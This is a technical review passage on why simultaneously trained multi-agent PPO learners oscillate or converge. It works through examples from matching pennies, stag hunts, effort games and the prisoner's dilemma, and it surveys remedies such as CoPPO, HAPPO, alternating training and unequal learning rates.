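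Smaller steps therefore fix the problem in this game, but the safe size depends on the agents' current policies. If both act with probability 0.39, raising both probabilities by more than 0.02 lowers the reward. A 20% increase, which the usual clip allows, takes them to 0.468 and lowers the reward by 0.023. How PPO moves so close to an indifference point needs a separate analysis.

Updating the agents one at a time works better. If each agent starts with a 0.2 probability of acting, the first switches to always acting, which raises the expected reward to 1.4. The second then stops acting because its partner always acts, and the reward reaches its maximum of 2. With small simultaneous updates, agents that start with identical policies keep identical policies and end up with an expected reward of 0.8.

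Simultaneous updates can lower the shared reward even when each agent's step is limited. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents draw numbers from normal distributions with variance 1 and receive the product as a shared reward. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, and each agent may move its mean by at most 1. The first agent moves up to 0.75 because its partner's mean is positive, and the second moves down to −0.75 because its partner's is negative. The expected reward falls from −0.06 to −0.56. If the second agent instead updates after the first, it moves up to 1.25 and the expected reward rises to 0.94.

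In both examples the agents share one return, so the interaction depends on the product of their steps and becomes negligible when the steps are small. The linear penalty in Sun and colleagues' theorem is larger than necessary here. In the stag hunt, however, hunter A receives its own payoff, and B's move affects that payoff in direct proportion to B's step. This is why learners in some games with private payoffs can keep cycling however small their steps are.

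### Clipping the team's ratio instead of each agent's

Several algorithms change PPO's update to account for the partners' moves. The published tests discussed below mostly compare rewards or win rates, and some also track the variance (noise) of an estimate. These measures don't show how often a policy reverses direction within a run, so the tests are at best indirect evidence about oscillation.

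Sun and colleagues propose an alternative, joint-ratio PPO, which clips the product of all the agents' ratios. This treats the team as a single agent, so the single-agent bound applies again. On the StarCraft maps with 10 and 27 agents, joint-ratio PPO did better than separate clipping on returns, win rates and total policy change at a clipping limit of 0.1, and its lead was larger at 0.5.

Joint clipping requires an advantage for the joint action. Sun and colleagues expect this requirement to limit the method to small teams, although it worked well with 27 agents. The agents also share one clipping limit. *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) notes that if some agents have already changed their policies a lot, the product of the agents' probability ratios may be so close to the limit that another agent can hardly change its own. In a game with private payoffs,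 there is no single advantage for the joint action.

Wu and colleagues propose CoPPO, which coordinates the agents' step sizes. Each agent keeps its own objective, but the algorithm multiplies each recorded advantage by the other agents' ratios and recomputes this weight during the update. In the game above, if one agent acted and its partner didn't, but the partner has since become more likely to act, the partner's ratio for that episode is below 1 and the success counts for less. Episodes in which both acted count for more. This weighting makes old data a better estimate of what the partner's current policy would produce.

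Multiplying the partners' ratios adds noise. Suppose each partner moves from 0.5 to 0.6 on one of two actions, so that its ratio is either 1.2 or 0.8, with a variance of 0.04. The product of nine such ratios has a variance of 0.42, and the product of 26 has a variance of 1.77. CoPPO clips this product as well as the agent's overall ratio, and uses a narrower range for the product. Narrowing that range reduces noise but hides more of the partners' changes, and intermediate settings did best in the tests.

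Wu and colleagues designed a game in which four agents each choose one of nine actions. They receive a reward of 50 if all four match, −50 if exactly three match and −40 otherwise. Over 100 runs of 10,000 steps, CoPPO received more reward than MAPPO and two other methods, and its gradients varied least. When one agent broke a match, the other three had only small advantages for changing their own actions, so they stayed near the solution. Preventing oscillation would require something close to this, but a policy can still drift steadily back and forth when its gradient variance is low.

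On StarCraft, CoPPO beat MAPPO on several maps, and its results varied less between runs. We can't tell from this whether the policies were steady within each run.

### Updating one agent at a time

HAPPO, introduced by Kuba and colleagues, updates the agents one after another on the same batch. It splits the joint advantage into a sum of each agent's advantage given the actions of the agents before it. In the game where each agent acts with probability 0.2, acting has an advantage of 0.8 for the first agent, because it raises the expected reward from 0.6 to 1.4. If the first agent acts, the second agent's advantage is +0.6 for not acting and −2.4 for acting. Adding the two agents' advantages gives the true joint advantage, which is 1.4 when one agent acts and −1.6 when both do. Agents that update simultaneously would each use the +0.8 advantage for acting without accounting for the −2.4.

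In HAPPO, the second agent estimates its advantage by multiplying the recorded joint advantage by the ratio of the first agent's new action probability to its old one. A third agent uses the product of the first two agents' ratios, and so on. This is the same reweighting as in CoPPO, but it includes only agents that have already finished their updates.

Kuba and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this procedure never lowers the joint return, because any agent can leave its policy unchanged if no change helps. If the agents update in random order, every joint policy the procedure can converge to is a Nash equilibrium. The proof requires exact advantages and a penalty on the largest policy change in any state, whereas HAPPO uses estimated advantages and PPO's clip. A Nash equilibrium can be poor, like the one where both agents act 40% of the time and earn 0.8.

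The guarantee applies only when the players share a reward. In the effort game, a player whose partner works 70% of the time gains 0.1 by switching from always working to always shirking, but the partner loses 0.3. Updating in turn ensures that the player who updates benefits, but the other player's reward and the total can still fall.

The evidence for HAPPO comes mainly from simulated robots whose joints are split among several agents. HAPPO and a related method with an explicit limit on policy change got higher rewards than IPPO and MAPPO, with less variance, and the gap grew with the number of agents. But IPPO and MAPPO used one shared network for body parts that need different movements, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from sequential updates and how much from using separate networks. On three StarCraft maps, every method won all its games.

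Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, gave every algorithm separate networks, which makes the comparison cleaner. They also measured HAPPO's main drawback, the noise in its reweighted advantages. In their first example, a voting game that the team wins if at least half its members choose one action, all agents move the same way and the expected weight on the data reaches at least 19 by the tenth agent. On a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, the variance was 1 for the first agent and passed one million for agents late in the order. On a 27-agent StarCraft map, HAPPO's learning was visibly unstable.

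Le and Ta's remedy caps the weight at 1. The variance then stayed around 1 and the instability on the StarCraft map disappeared, although MAPPO still did slightly better there. The capped version of HAPPO did best on the robot tasks overall. Le and Ta also note that high variance didn't always hurt performance. Their stability measurements cover advantages and learning curves, with at least three runs per setting.

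*Order Matters* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) addresses another gap in HAPPO, which guarantees improvement in the joint return but not for each agent's update, so one agent can undo part of an earlier agent's gain. The paper's method, A2PO, corrects each advantage estimate for earlier agents' changes at every later step of the episode and caps the correction weights at 1. On four benchmarks, it earned higher rewards than strong baselines and needed less data. The paper also compares error bounds for the main algorithms. In a game with one decision, the bounds for CoPPO and HAPPO shrink to zero, but MAPPO's does not, because MAPPO ignores the other agents' policy changes.

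The order in which agents update matters in some settings. Le and Ta found little difference between a fixed and a random order on two robot tasks, but in *SeeUPO* (2026), where language-model agents act one after another, random order failed because it broke the link between acting and updating. *SAT* (2026) also updates a team of language models in turn. It scores whole responses, on the grounds that scoring individual words invites errors as agents change one by one.

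Sequential updates cannot always easily replace simultaneous ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the extra computation need not be a concern, but some methods depend on all agents updating at the same time. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) measures each agent's change from one shared reference policy and relies on PPO's clip to keep the joint update safe. With sequential updates, that reference would change during each iteration.

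### Frozen partners and pools of past partners

In alternating training, one agent collects data and updates while its partners' policies stay fixed, then another agent takes its turn. This removes the exogenous shift during each turn, so the single-agent bound applies to the learner's own return. Each batch trains only one agent, so with n agents each receives 1/n of the collected data, as Wang and colleagues point out for an algorithm that trains this way.

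Very short turns leave the partner almost as changeable as in simultaneous training, while very long turns may let the learner adapt completely to a partner that then changes. In the stag hunt example, if A goes first, it gains the predicted 0.05 by moving to 0.6. But because A's rate is now below 0.7, B then moves toward Hare, and A has to follow. The pair ends in joint Hare, so alternating avoids the bad prediction but does not produce cooperation.

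Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, train agents with frozen partners in a game where two players land a spacecraft, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They froze partners because simultaneous learning makes the environment unstable and lets a pair develop conventions that strangers don't share. Even their baseline with two learning agents staggers the updates, so no condition updates both agents at once, and their cross-play scores can't show how much freezing steadied training.

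Another option is to train with a pool of past partners. In fictitious co-play, which Simmons and colleagues use as a baseline, the pool is a fixed set of self-play agents saved at different stages of training, and the learner meets a randomly chosen one in each episode. If new agents instead replace old ones during training, the average partner changes slowly. With 45 partners, the pool size in that study, replacing one can change the average cooperation rate by at most 0.022.

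The learner then responds to its partners' past policies as well as their current ones. If three stored partner policies in a stag hunt choose Stag with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, their average is 0.53, and the learner's best response is Hare, even if the newest policy is the one at 0.9. The policies in the pool also have to be trained or stored. Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz found that PPO could learn their van-charging task only with a pool of historical policies, training on single-van data, and a starting policy copied from a simple rule. A rival method that evolves networks by trial and selection needed none of these. Their finding is about whether PPO learned the task, and does not isolate the pool's effect on swings between strategies.

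### Aligning the agents' gradients

Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, attribute "equilibrium oscillations" to simultaneous learning and propose to reduce them by adding a common direction to every agent's PPO step. Each agent computes its own gradient, the direction in which changing its parameters raises the return. GRASP then finds the shortest weighted average of these gradients, which never points against any of them. For the gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1), this average is (0.4, 0.8).

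Aligning the agents' gradients doesn't always help. In the game where both agents act with probability 0.2, the problem is that both agents move the same way. Both gradients equal 1, so the common direction is also 1 and GRASP doubles each agent's step. In Kuba and colleagues' example with the bell curves, the gradients are 0.25 and −0.25, so the common direction is 0 and GRASP leaves the harmful update unchanged. When agents have separate networks, averaging their gradients also assumes that the same parameter plays the same role in each network.

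Zhou and colleagues prove that their learning process has an equilibrium, but this does not show that training reaches it. Their arguments for convergence rely on small steps and on PPO's clip keeping updates within a safe region, an assumption that the examples above undermine.

Zhou and colleagues ran each task three times. On the StarCraft map MMM2, GRASP won 96.7% of games, against 71.7% for MAPPO and 50.9% for HAPPO. MAPPO won 90.6% on that map in Yu and colleagues' experiments, so part of GRASP's margin may come from a weak baseline. On the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, GRASP averaged 78.3% with a standard deviation of 36 points. On one task from the newer StarCraft benchmark, MAPPO won more games than GRASP, 57.1% to 46.7%. Zhou and colleagues report win rates and reward curves but do not measure the oscillation that GRASP is meant to reduce, so its higher win rates could also come from faster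 learning, larger steps or better exploration.

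## Which games make learners cycle and which do not

Some pairs of learners cycle even when nothing goes wrong in training. To find out which games cause this, theorists study learners that know the exact gradient of their expected payoff and adjust their action probabilities in small steps along it. This removes sampling noise and critic error, so any remaining cycle must come from the payoffs. If a game has no cycle under these conditions, a PPO run that oscillates in it does so for some other reason.

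### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

Let x be the matcher's probability of heads minus one half, and y the same for its opponent. The coins agree with probability 1/2 + 2xy, so the matcher's expected payoff is 4xy and the opponent's is −4xy. The slopes are therefore 4y for the matcher and −4x for the opponent. If both players move at the same time, by 0.05 times their slopes, the update is

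x(new) = x + 0.2y
y(new) = y − 0.2x

Squaring and adding the two lines shows that x² + y² grows by a factor of 1.04 at each step, so the distance from equilibrium grows by about 2% per step and doubles in about 35 steps.

Suppose the matcher starts at 60% heads and the opponent at 50%, and each correctly follows the slope of its own payoff. The opponent moves towards tails to avoid a match, and the matcher follows. Once the matcher shows mostly tails, the opponent turns back towards heads, and the matcher follows again. One circuit takes about 32 steps. After 86 steps, one player's probability of heads hits its limit, and from then on the pair circles along the edges of the range.

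Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop the circling. With steps of 0.05, the distance grows by 87% per circuit. With steps of 0.005, it grows by 6.5%, and a circuit takes about 314 steps. As the step size approaches zero, the path approaches a closed circle.

The spiral also disappears if the players take turns updating, so that the opponent reacts to the matcher's new policy instead of its old one. The quantity x² + y² + 0.2xy then stays constant, so a pair that starts at a distance of 0.1 stays between 0.095 and 0.105. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves this for zero-sum games in general, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Its condition allows steps up to 0.5 here, ten times the size used above. The proof assumes that strategies can take any value, but it still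 applies here because a loop this small never reaches the limits of 0 and 1.

When players update in turn, their strategies keep cycling, and only the average settles. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan and Iyengar, 2025) shows that, when strategies are kept within their limits, the error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T steps, provided that some equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. With simultaneous updates, the error appears to shrink only as 1/√T. An experimenter who saves only the last policy still gets an arbitrary point on the cycle.

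### Regularization, entropy and prediction

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that learners can keep cycling under a whole family of penalties on extreme policies. Each learner adds up what each action would have earned so far, then plays the mixture that maximizes this total minus a penalty for concentrating on few actions. In zero-sum games with an equilibrium that mixes all actions, almost every learning path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds for any standard penalty, even if each player uses a different one. Convergence is possible only if the game has a single equilibrium and no player randomizes in it.

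PPO's entropy bonus works differently. In Mertikopoulos and colleagues' setting the penalty stays fixed while the payoff totals accumulate, whereas PPO adds the bonus afresh at every update, so it keeps pulling the policy back towards even probabilities. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, a bonus with weight c adds about −4cx and −4cy to the two slopes. With simultaneous steps of 0.05, each step then multiplies the distance by

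√((1 − 0.2c)² + 0.04).

At an entropy weight of c = 0.01, this factor is 1.018, so the pair still spirals outward almost as fast as before. Above about c = 0.10 the pair spirals inward, and at c = 0.2 the distance shrinks by about 2% per step. This fits Murphy's observation that competitive two-player games need larger entropy weights than single-agent tasks.

In *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) prove that continuous-time Q-learning converges with any positive amount of exploration if every pair of connected players has opposed payoffs. The policies converge to an equilibrium of the game with exploration included. This can differ from an equilibrium of the original game, but Hussain and colleagues bound the difference.

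Another remedy, which Song, Wang and Zhang (2019) propose in *Convergence of Multi-Agent Learning with a Finite Step Size in General-Sum Games*, is for each player to forecast its partner's next policy from the partner's slope and respond to that forecast. In matching pennies, a forecast one step of 0.05 ahead changes the matcher's update to x(new) = 0.96x + 0.2y, and the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 2% per step. Song and colleagues prove convergence for all two-player, two-action games. Their method requires players to know each other's policies and slopes, which separately trained PPO agents do not.

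### A sign test for two-action games

*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013; first appeared in 2000) identifies which two-player, two-action games produce loops. The test uses one number for each player, the change in the advantage of the player's first action over their second as the partner's probability q of playing their own first action goes from 0 to 1. In the stag hunt, the advantage of Stag is 10q − 7, so the number is 10 for both hunters. In the effort game, the advantage of working is 0.6 − q, so the number is −1 for both players. In matching pennies, it is 4 for the matcher and −4 for the opponent.

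If the two numbers have opposite signs, one player moves towards its partner's action while the other moves away from it. As long as both players' indifference points lie strictly between 0 and 1, the policies follow ellipses around the mixed equilibrium. If the signs agree, or either number is zero, the policies settle at an equilibrium on the edge of the range. Singh and colleagues prove this for infinitely small steps and extend it to steps that shrink over time. They also prove that the players' average payoffs always approach those of an equilibrium, even when the policies circle. A long-run average of reward can therefore level off while the policies keep moving.

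In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, both players have the same number, so the signs can't differ and the game can't produce such a loop. The stag hunt, the effort game and the prisoner's dilemma are all examples.

Learners can still cycle in a cooperation game if the players have different roles. Suppose one player in the effort game is a trainee who benefits from working only alongside someone else, so its advantage from working is q − 0.6, where q is the probability that its partner works. The partner still does better by working only when the trainee shirks. The trainee's advantage now rises with the partner's probability of working (slope +1), while the partner's falls with the trainee's (slope −1), and the pair circles around the point where both work 60% of the time.

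*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) sorts the same games by two quantities, coordination and dominance. Coordination is the product of the two players' numbers. Dominance is the absolute value of another product, in which each player's factor is its total payoff from its first action minus its total payoff from its second. With some exceptions, when dominance is larger than the absolute value of coordination, at least one player has an action that is better whatever the partner does. The values below use the payoffs given earlier, with prison years counted as negative.

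| Game | Coordination | Dominance | Type | Result of small, exact steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −16 | 0 | Discoordination | Endless circling |
| Stag hunt | 100 | 16 | Coordination | Joint Stag or joint Hare |
| Effort game | 1 | 0.04 | Anticoordination | One player works, the other shirks |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 9 | Dominance-solvable | Both betray |

Pangallo and colleagues study a learning rule from behavioral economics that includes several common rules as special cases. In discoordination games, players who adapt quickly fall into regular cycles or into chaos. Players who forget quickly or respond weakly to payoffs settle on nearly random play, which can be far from the equilibrium.

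The symmetry argument fails with three actions. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, but it is also a zero-sum game whose equilibrium mixes all three actions, so its learners cycle, by the result of Mertikopoulos and colleagues. Lloyd Shapley's 1964 example, which Pangallo and colleagues describe, is a similar game with three actions per player. Each player makes the best reply to the average of the other's past play. This rule reaches the equilibrium in matching pennies, but in Shapley's game play spirals away from it in cycles whose length grows exponentially, so even the averages don't settle.

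### Potential games

A second, more general reason why stag hunt learners settle also applies to games with many players and many steps. A game is a potential game if a single function Φ of everyone's policies tracks each player's incentives: whenever one player changes its policy alone, its expected payoff and Φ change by the same amount. If all players share one reward, Φ is that reward. For the stag hunt, with p and q as the hunters' probabilities of choosing Stag,

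Φ = 10pq − 7p − 7q.

The slope of Φ with respect to p is 10q − 7, which is the first hunter's advantage from Stag. Likewise, the slope with respect to q is the second hunter's advantage from Stag. When both hunters follow their own slopes at the same time, they perform gradient ascent on Φ. If the steps are small enough, each one increases Φ, so the policies cannot cycle back to an earlier point.

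This helps to interpret the earlier example, in which hunter A's expected payoff fell after both hunters updated, although A's surrogate had predicted a gain. Φ rose from −5.00 to −4.85 over the same update. A learner's return can drop even while the pair is moving toward an equilibrium.

A higher Φ can come with lower payoffs. Φ has its higher peak, 0, at joint Hare, where each hunter earns 2, and its lower peak, −4, at joint Stag, where each earns 5. This is possible because Φ measures how a hunter's change affects its own payoff, but not how it affects its partner's.

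The starting point determines which peak the pair reaches. With steps of 0.05 times the slope, two hunters with equal probabilities move half as far again from 0.7 at every step:

| Step | Start at 0.75 | Start at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.813 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 0.869 | 0.531 |
| 4 | 0.953 | 0.447 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.320 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.130 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |

If both hunters start on the same side of 0.7, neither changes direction. If they start on opposite sides, the sum of their signed distances from 0.7 decides the outcome, because the sum grows by half at each step while the difference halves. They reach joint Stag only if their starting probabilities of choosing Stag add up to more than 1.4. A start at 0.5 and 0.75 therefore ends in joint Hare. A rises from 0.5 to 0.525 at the first step, then falls once B drops below 0.7, while B falls throughout. With small exact steps,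 the pair never changes direction more than once.

The effort game is also a potential game, with Φ = 0.6p + 0.6q − pq. Any difference between the players' probabilities of working grows, so one ends up working and the other shirking. Players converge to the mixed equilibrium, where both work 60% of the time, only if their policies are identical. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) show more generally that gradient learners avoid some equilibria, even in potential games.

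*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to games with many states. If all agents update simultaneously, each following the exact slope of its own return, the policies reach a point where no agent can gain more than ε by changing alone, within a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². If the agents instead estimate their slopes from sampled episodes and keep a fixed minimum of random exploration, the bound is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64 rather than 4. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) shows that natural policy gradient, a method closer to PPO that measures each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, also converges if its steps are small enough. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural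 Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of iterations to the order of 1/ε when the agents can evaluate their policies exactly.

These theorems cover agents that take small steps and adjust a table of probabilities or a similarly simple policy. PPO uses neural networks, takes several epochs of clipped steps on each noisy batch, and relies on an imperfect critic, so a PPO run in a two-action stag hunt can oscillate without contradicting the theorems. The oscillation must then come from the step size, the noise, the critic or the optimizer, because the payoffs alone would not make the agents reverse direction repeatedly.

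In games with many states, the theorems may not apply even if each encounter looks like a stag hunt. Leonardos and colleagues construct games in which every state is a potential game but the whole is not, because the agents' actions also affect which state comes next. One of their sufficient conditions for the whole to be a potential game is that actions have no such effect, and games where agents walk around a map don't meet it. Much less is known about games that are neither potential nor zero-sum. According to *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022), it was still an open question whether one algorithm could make the current policies, and not just their averages, converge in both potential and zero-sum Markov games.

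### What PPO learned in stag hunts

*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives an upper bound on the chance that policy gradient leads two learners with random starting probabilities to joint Stag, the better equilibrium. With the payoffs used here, the bound is 51%, the chance that at least one hunter starts above 0.7. With small exact steps, the learners reach joint Stag only 18% of the time, because their starting probabilities must add up to more than 1.4. Two policies that both start near 0.5, as untrained networks often do, always end in joint Hare.

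Tang and colleagues also ran PPO on stag hunts in which each player received 4 for joint Stag and 1 for joint Hare. A player hunting the hare alone received 3, and one hunting the stag alone received a penalty of between 5 and 100. In ten runs per setting, PPO rarely reached joint Stag, and it did so less often as the penalty grew. Their upper bound on the probability of reaching joint Stag falls from 27% at a penalty of 5 to 2% at a penalty of 100.

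PPO agents also settled into the safe equilibrium in larger games. In a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, two players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Cooperating players can trap prey more easily, but the larger player can also eat its partner. PPO agents first learned to hunt and sometimes cooperated. Then one agent happened to attack the other and received a large bonus, the policies became more aggressive, and the agents ended up hunting far apart. Cooperation in such a run would rise and then fall once before the agents settle into the safe equilibrium.

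One remedy, reward randomization, draws new payoffs at random, trains a pair in each altered game, and picks the pair that does best under the original payoffs. If necessary, PPO then trains that pair further in the original game. Some of the altered stag hunts make Stag the easy choice. Once both hunters choose Stag well above the rate at which the two choices have equal expected reward in the original game, training on the original payoffs keeps them there. With payoffs drawn evenly between −1 and 1, each attempt has at least a 40% chance of finding joint Stag however risky the original game is, so the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is over 99%. In a version of Agar.io without a penalty for losing mass, the method earned an average reward of 8.9 over three runs. Training the same number of ordinary PPO policies in parallel earned 3.3, also averaged over three runs,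 and produced no cooperation.

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, trained IPPO agents with separate networks on a five-by-five grid with one stag and two plants. Two agents on the stag's square earn 25 each, an agent there alone loses 1, and a plant is worth 2. The episode ends when both agents have received a reward. They ran each of eight versions five times. The versions differed in whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places and whether the stag moved towards the nearest agent or at random.

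In three of the four versions with a randomly moving stag, the agents almost always foraged, earning a combined reward of about 4 out of a possible 50. In the other five versions they hunted more but never consistently reached 50, which Yasir and colleagues call a mixed strategy. Their curves average five runs, so they don't show whether individual policies switched back and forth or some runs hunted while others foraged.

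Yasir and colleagues describe foraging as the risk-dominant equilibrium, but under their payoffs hunting is risk-dominant. If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting earns 26q − 1 on average and foraging earns 2, so hunting is better once q exceeds 11.5%. Against a partner who chooses evenly, hunting earns 12. With payoffs measured by pairing the trained policies, the indifference point is between 10% and 19% in the three foraging versions. The difficulty more likely lies in getting two untrained agents onto the stag's square at the same time while it moves. The agents need much less skill to meet there when the stag approaches the nearest one.

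In a further test, Yasir and colleagues first trained agents with no reward for foraging and a small penalty for each step, then restored the original rewards. The agents kept hunting and earned far more than the foragers had. So the better outcome was stable once the agents had found it, as in the two-action stag hunt.

The researchers also tried other settings and trained for twelve times as long, without improvement. But every run made 30 passes over each batch and used a clipping limit of at least 0.2. Yu and colleagues had recommended at most 15 passes and tighter clipping when agents learn simultaneously, so the search left out the settings most likely to help.

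### The prisoner's dilemma and learners that anticipate learning

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, gradient learners settle on defection. In the repeated version, players can reward each other's cooperation and some equilibria are cooperative, but ordinary learners still usually end up defecting.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give a condition that explains this. In their game, a player who cooperates loses c and its partner gains b. A player's reciprocity is how much more likely it is to cooperate after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. Each additional act of cooperation loses the player c and returns b times the partner's reciprocity, so cooperating raises its payoff only if that reciprocity is above c/b. When b is twice c, this threshold is 0.5, but partners with random strategies have an average reciprocity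 of zero. The gradient therefore points towards defection from the start, and defection by one player gives the other no reason to cooperate.

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a method from 2018, has each player calculate how its partner would update in response to the player's current policy, then follow the gradient of its own payoff after that update. This discourages defection, because defecting teaches the partner to defect.

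*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains when learning-aware players learn to cooperate. A learning-aware player that faces an ordinary learner learns extortion: it cooperates just enough to make its partner cooperate more than it does. When two players with extortionate policies meet, the same objective moves both towards cooperation. Cooperation therefore needs both an incentive to shape the partner's learning and a partner that resists extortion. LOLA with a few look-ahead steps meets both conditions because the simulated partner stays close to the real one. With many steps, the simulated partner drifts towards an ordinary learner, so both players try to extort each other and both get low rewards.

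LOLA needs access to the partner's parameters. Meulemans and colleagues propose COALA-PG, which instead learns from long histories that show the partner changing between episodes. It credits each action with rewards from later episodes across the whole batch, because the partner learns from the whole batch. COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when they trained with both ordinary learners and other COALA-PG agents, but not when they trained without the ordinary learners. In a simplified game of picking apples and cleaning a river, they also shared the cleaning more fairly and attacked each other less than agents trained with earlier methods.

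These methods address which equilibrium the learners reach. Ordinary learners already converge in the prisoner's dilemma, but to a bad outcome, so achieving cooperation there does not show that a method reduces oscillation. The same applies to reward randomization in the stag hunt. Risk aversion can also lead to convergence, since it can change the equilibria themselves.

### Unequal learning rates

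Wolfe and Plotkin found that a population of ordinary learners can reach cooperation if some learn faster than others. They simulated 2,500 players who all played each other and learned by following exact gradients. Each player's strategy consisted of the probabilities of cooperating after the opponent cooperates and after the opponent defects. When every player had a learning rate of 0.2, they all ended up always defecting. When the rates varied evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, the population converged on generous tit-for-tat, which nearly always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Players then earned close to the most the group could achieve.

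In both populations, players first stop forgiving defection because most of their partners reciprocate too little. Fast learners also stop returning cooperation. Slow learners have changed less by the time forgiveness has fallen sharply, and many still reliably return cooperation. In the varied population, enough of these reciprocators remain to make cooperation worthwhile again, and the others follow them.

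Generous tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of c/b, so every strategy earns the same against it. Small disturbances can push the population away from this point. With varied rates, the population returned in all 500 simulations, through swings that gradually died out, but with equal rates it never returned. A run that swings after a disturbance may therefore still be settling.

Wolfe and Plotkin also found cooperation in smaller populations, but less predictably. With ten players, only some of the simulated populations cooperated, while with 1,000 the payoffs and the spread of learning rates almost entirely determined the outcome. Random noise in the updates also led a large population with equal rates to cooperate, but two noisy learners alone still ended up defecting. Unequal learning rates don't stop the circling in matching pennies. If one player takes steps of 0.01 and the other steps of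 0.09, the path becomes a stretched spiral that still grows by about 0.7% per step on average.

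## How PPO overshoots and drifts near the indifference point

Two learners in the stag hunt or the effort game settle if they take small, exact steps. PPO takes larger, less exact steps because one batch can make an action 20% more likely, and it estimates the value of each action from a limited number of episodes. Near the indifference point, the two actions are worth almost the same, so the correct step is close to zero. A PPO policy can keep reversing direction there, even though the payoffs don't justify it.

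### A shared policy that never rests at 0.6

When both players of the effort game share one policy, the incentive always pushes the work probability p back toward 0.6. If every update moves the probability ratio to the clip limit of 1.2, the better action becomes 20% more likely each time.

At p = 0.62, shirking is slightly better. Its probability rises by 20%, from 0.38 to 0.456, so p falls to 0.544. Working is then better, and p rises by 20% to 0.653. The table continues the sequence and shows the same calculation with a clip limit of 1.05.

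| Update | p with a clip limit of 1.2 | p with a clip limit of 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 1 | 0.544 | 0.601 |
| 2 | 0.653 | 0.581 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.610 |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.591 |
| 5 | 0.640 | 0.620 |

Neither policy settles at 0.6. With the looser limit, an update that starts just above 0.6 lands near 0.52, and one that starts just below lands near 0.72, so p keeps moving between those values. The tighter limit narrows the range to 0.58–0.63, but p still oscillates.

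The exact maximum of the clipped objective is sometimes a little closer than this. From 0.544, for example, the objective peaks at 0.635 instead of 0.653, because the probability of shirking reaches its lower limit first. The swings become slightly narrower but continue.

The policy overshoots because its step doesn't shrink along with the gap in value between the two actions. Under exponential weights, a rule whose steps do shrink, the log-odds of working, ln(p/(1 − p)), change by a fixed step size times the gap, 0.6 − p. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2 × 2 Games* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) proves that two players with identical policies who use this rule converge to the 60% mix if the step size is below 8. The move from 0.62 to 0.544 changes the log-odds by 0.31 on a gap of 0.02, which corresponds to a step size of about 16. From 0.601, the same 20% rise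 in shirking would correspond to a step size of about 325. An update that always runs to the clip limit therefore has an effective step size that grows without bound as the policy approaches 0.6.

### Why a tiny gap can produce a large step

PPO's clipped objective peaks at the clip limit however small the gap in expected return between the actions, but a small gap makes the slope toward that peak gentle. Whether the policy reaches the peak depends on the number of passes over the batch (epochs), the learning rate and the scale of the advantages.

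The optimizer in the stag hunt example moves the policy's one parameter by 0.4 times the slope on each pass. When p is near 0.6, an update with K passes multiplies the distance between p and 0.6 by about 1 − 0.023K.

Normalization divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which is about 0.31 here because shirking yields either 1 or 0. This changes the multiplier to about 1 − 0.074K.

| Passes per batch | Multiplier, raw advantages | Multiplier, normalized advantages |
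|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.65 | −0.12 |
| 30 | 0.31 | −1.23 |

With a multiplier between 0 and 1, the policy approaches 0.6 from one side. Between −1 and 0, it crosses 0.6 at every update but ends up closer each time. Below −1, the swings grow until clipping limits them. Fewer passes or raw advantages can therefore end the overshoot, whereas tighter clipping only limits its size. Yu and colleagues' advice to use few epochs and a clipping limit below 0.2 is consistent with this, although they tested it on win rates and not on reversals.

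Decaying the learning rate also stops the swings in this example. With 30 passes and normalized advantages, lowering the rate from 0.4 to 0.1 during training raises the multiplier from −1.23 to 0.44, so the swings grow at first, then shrink, then stop.

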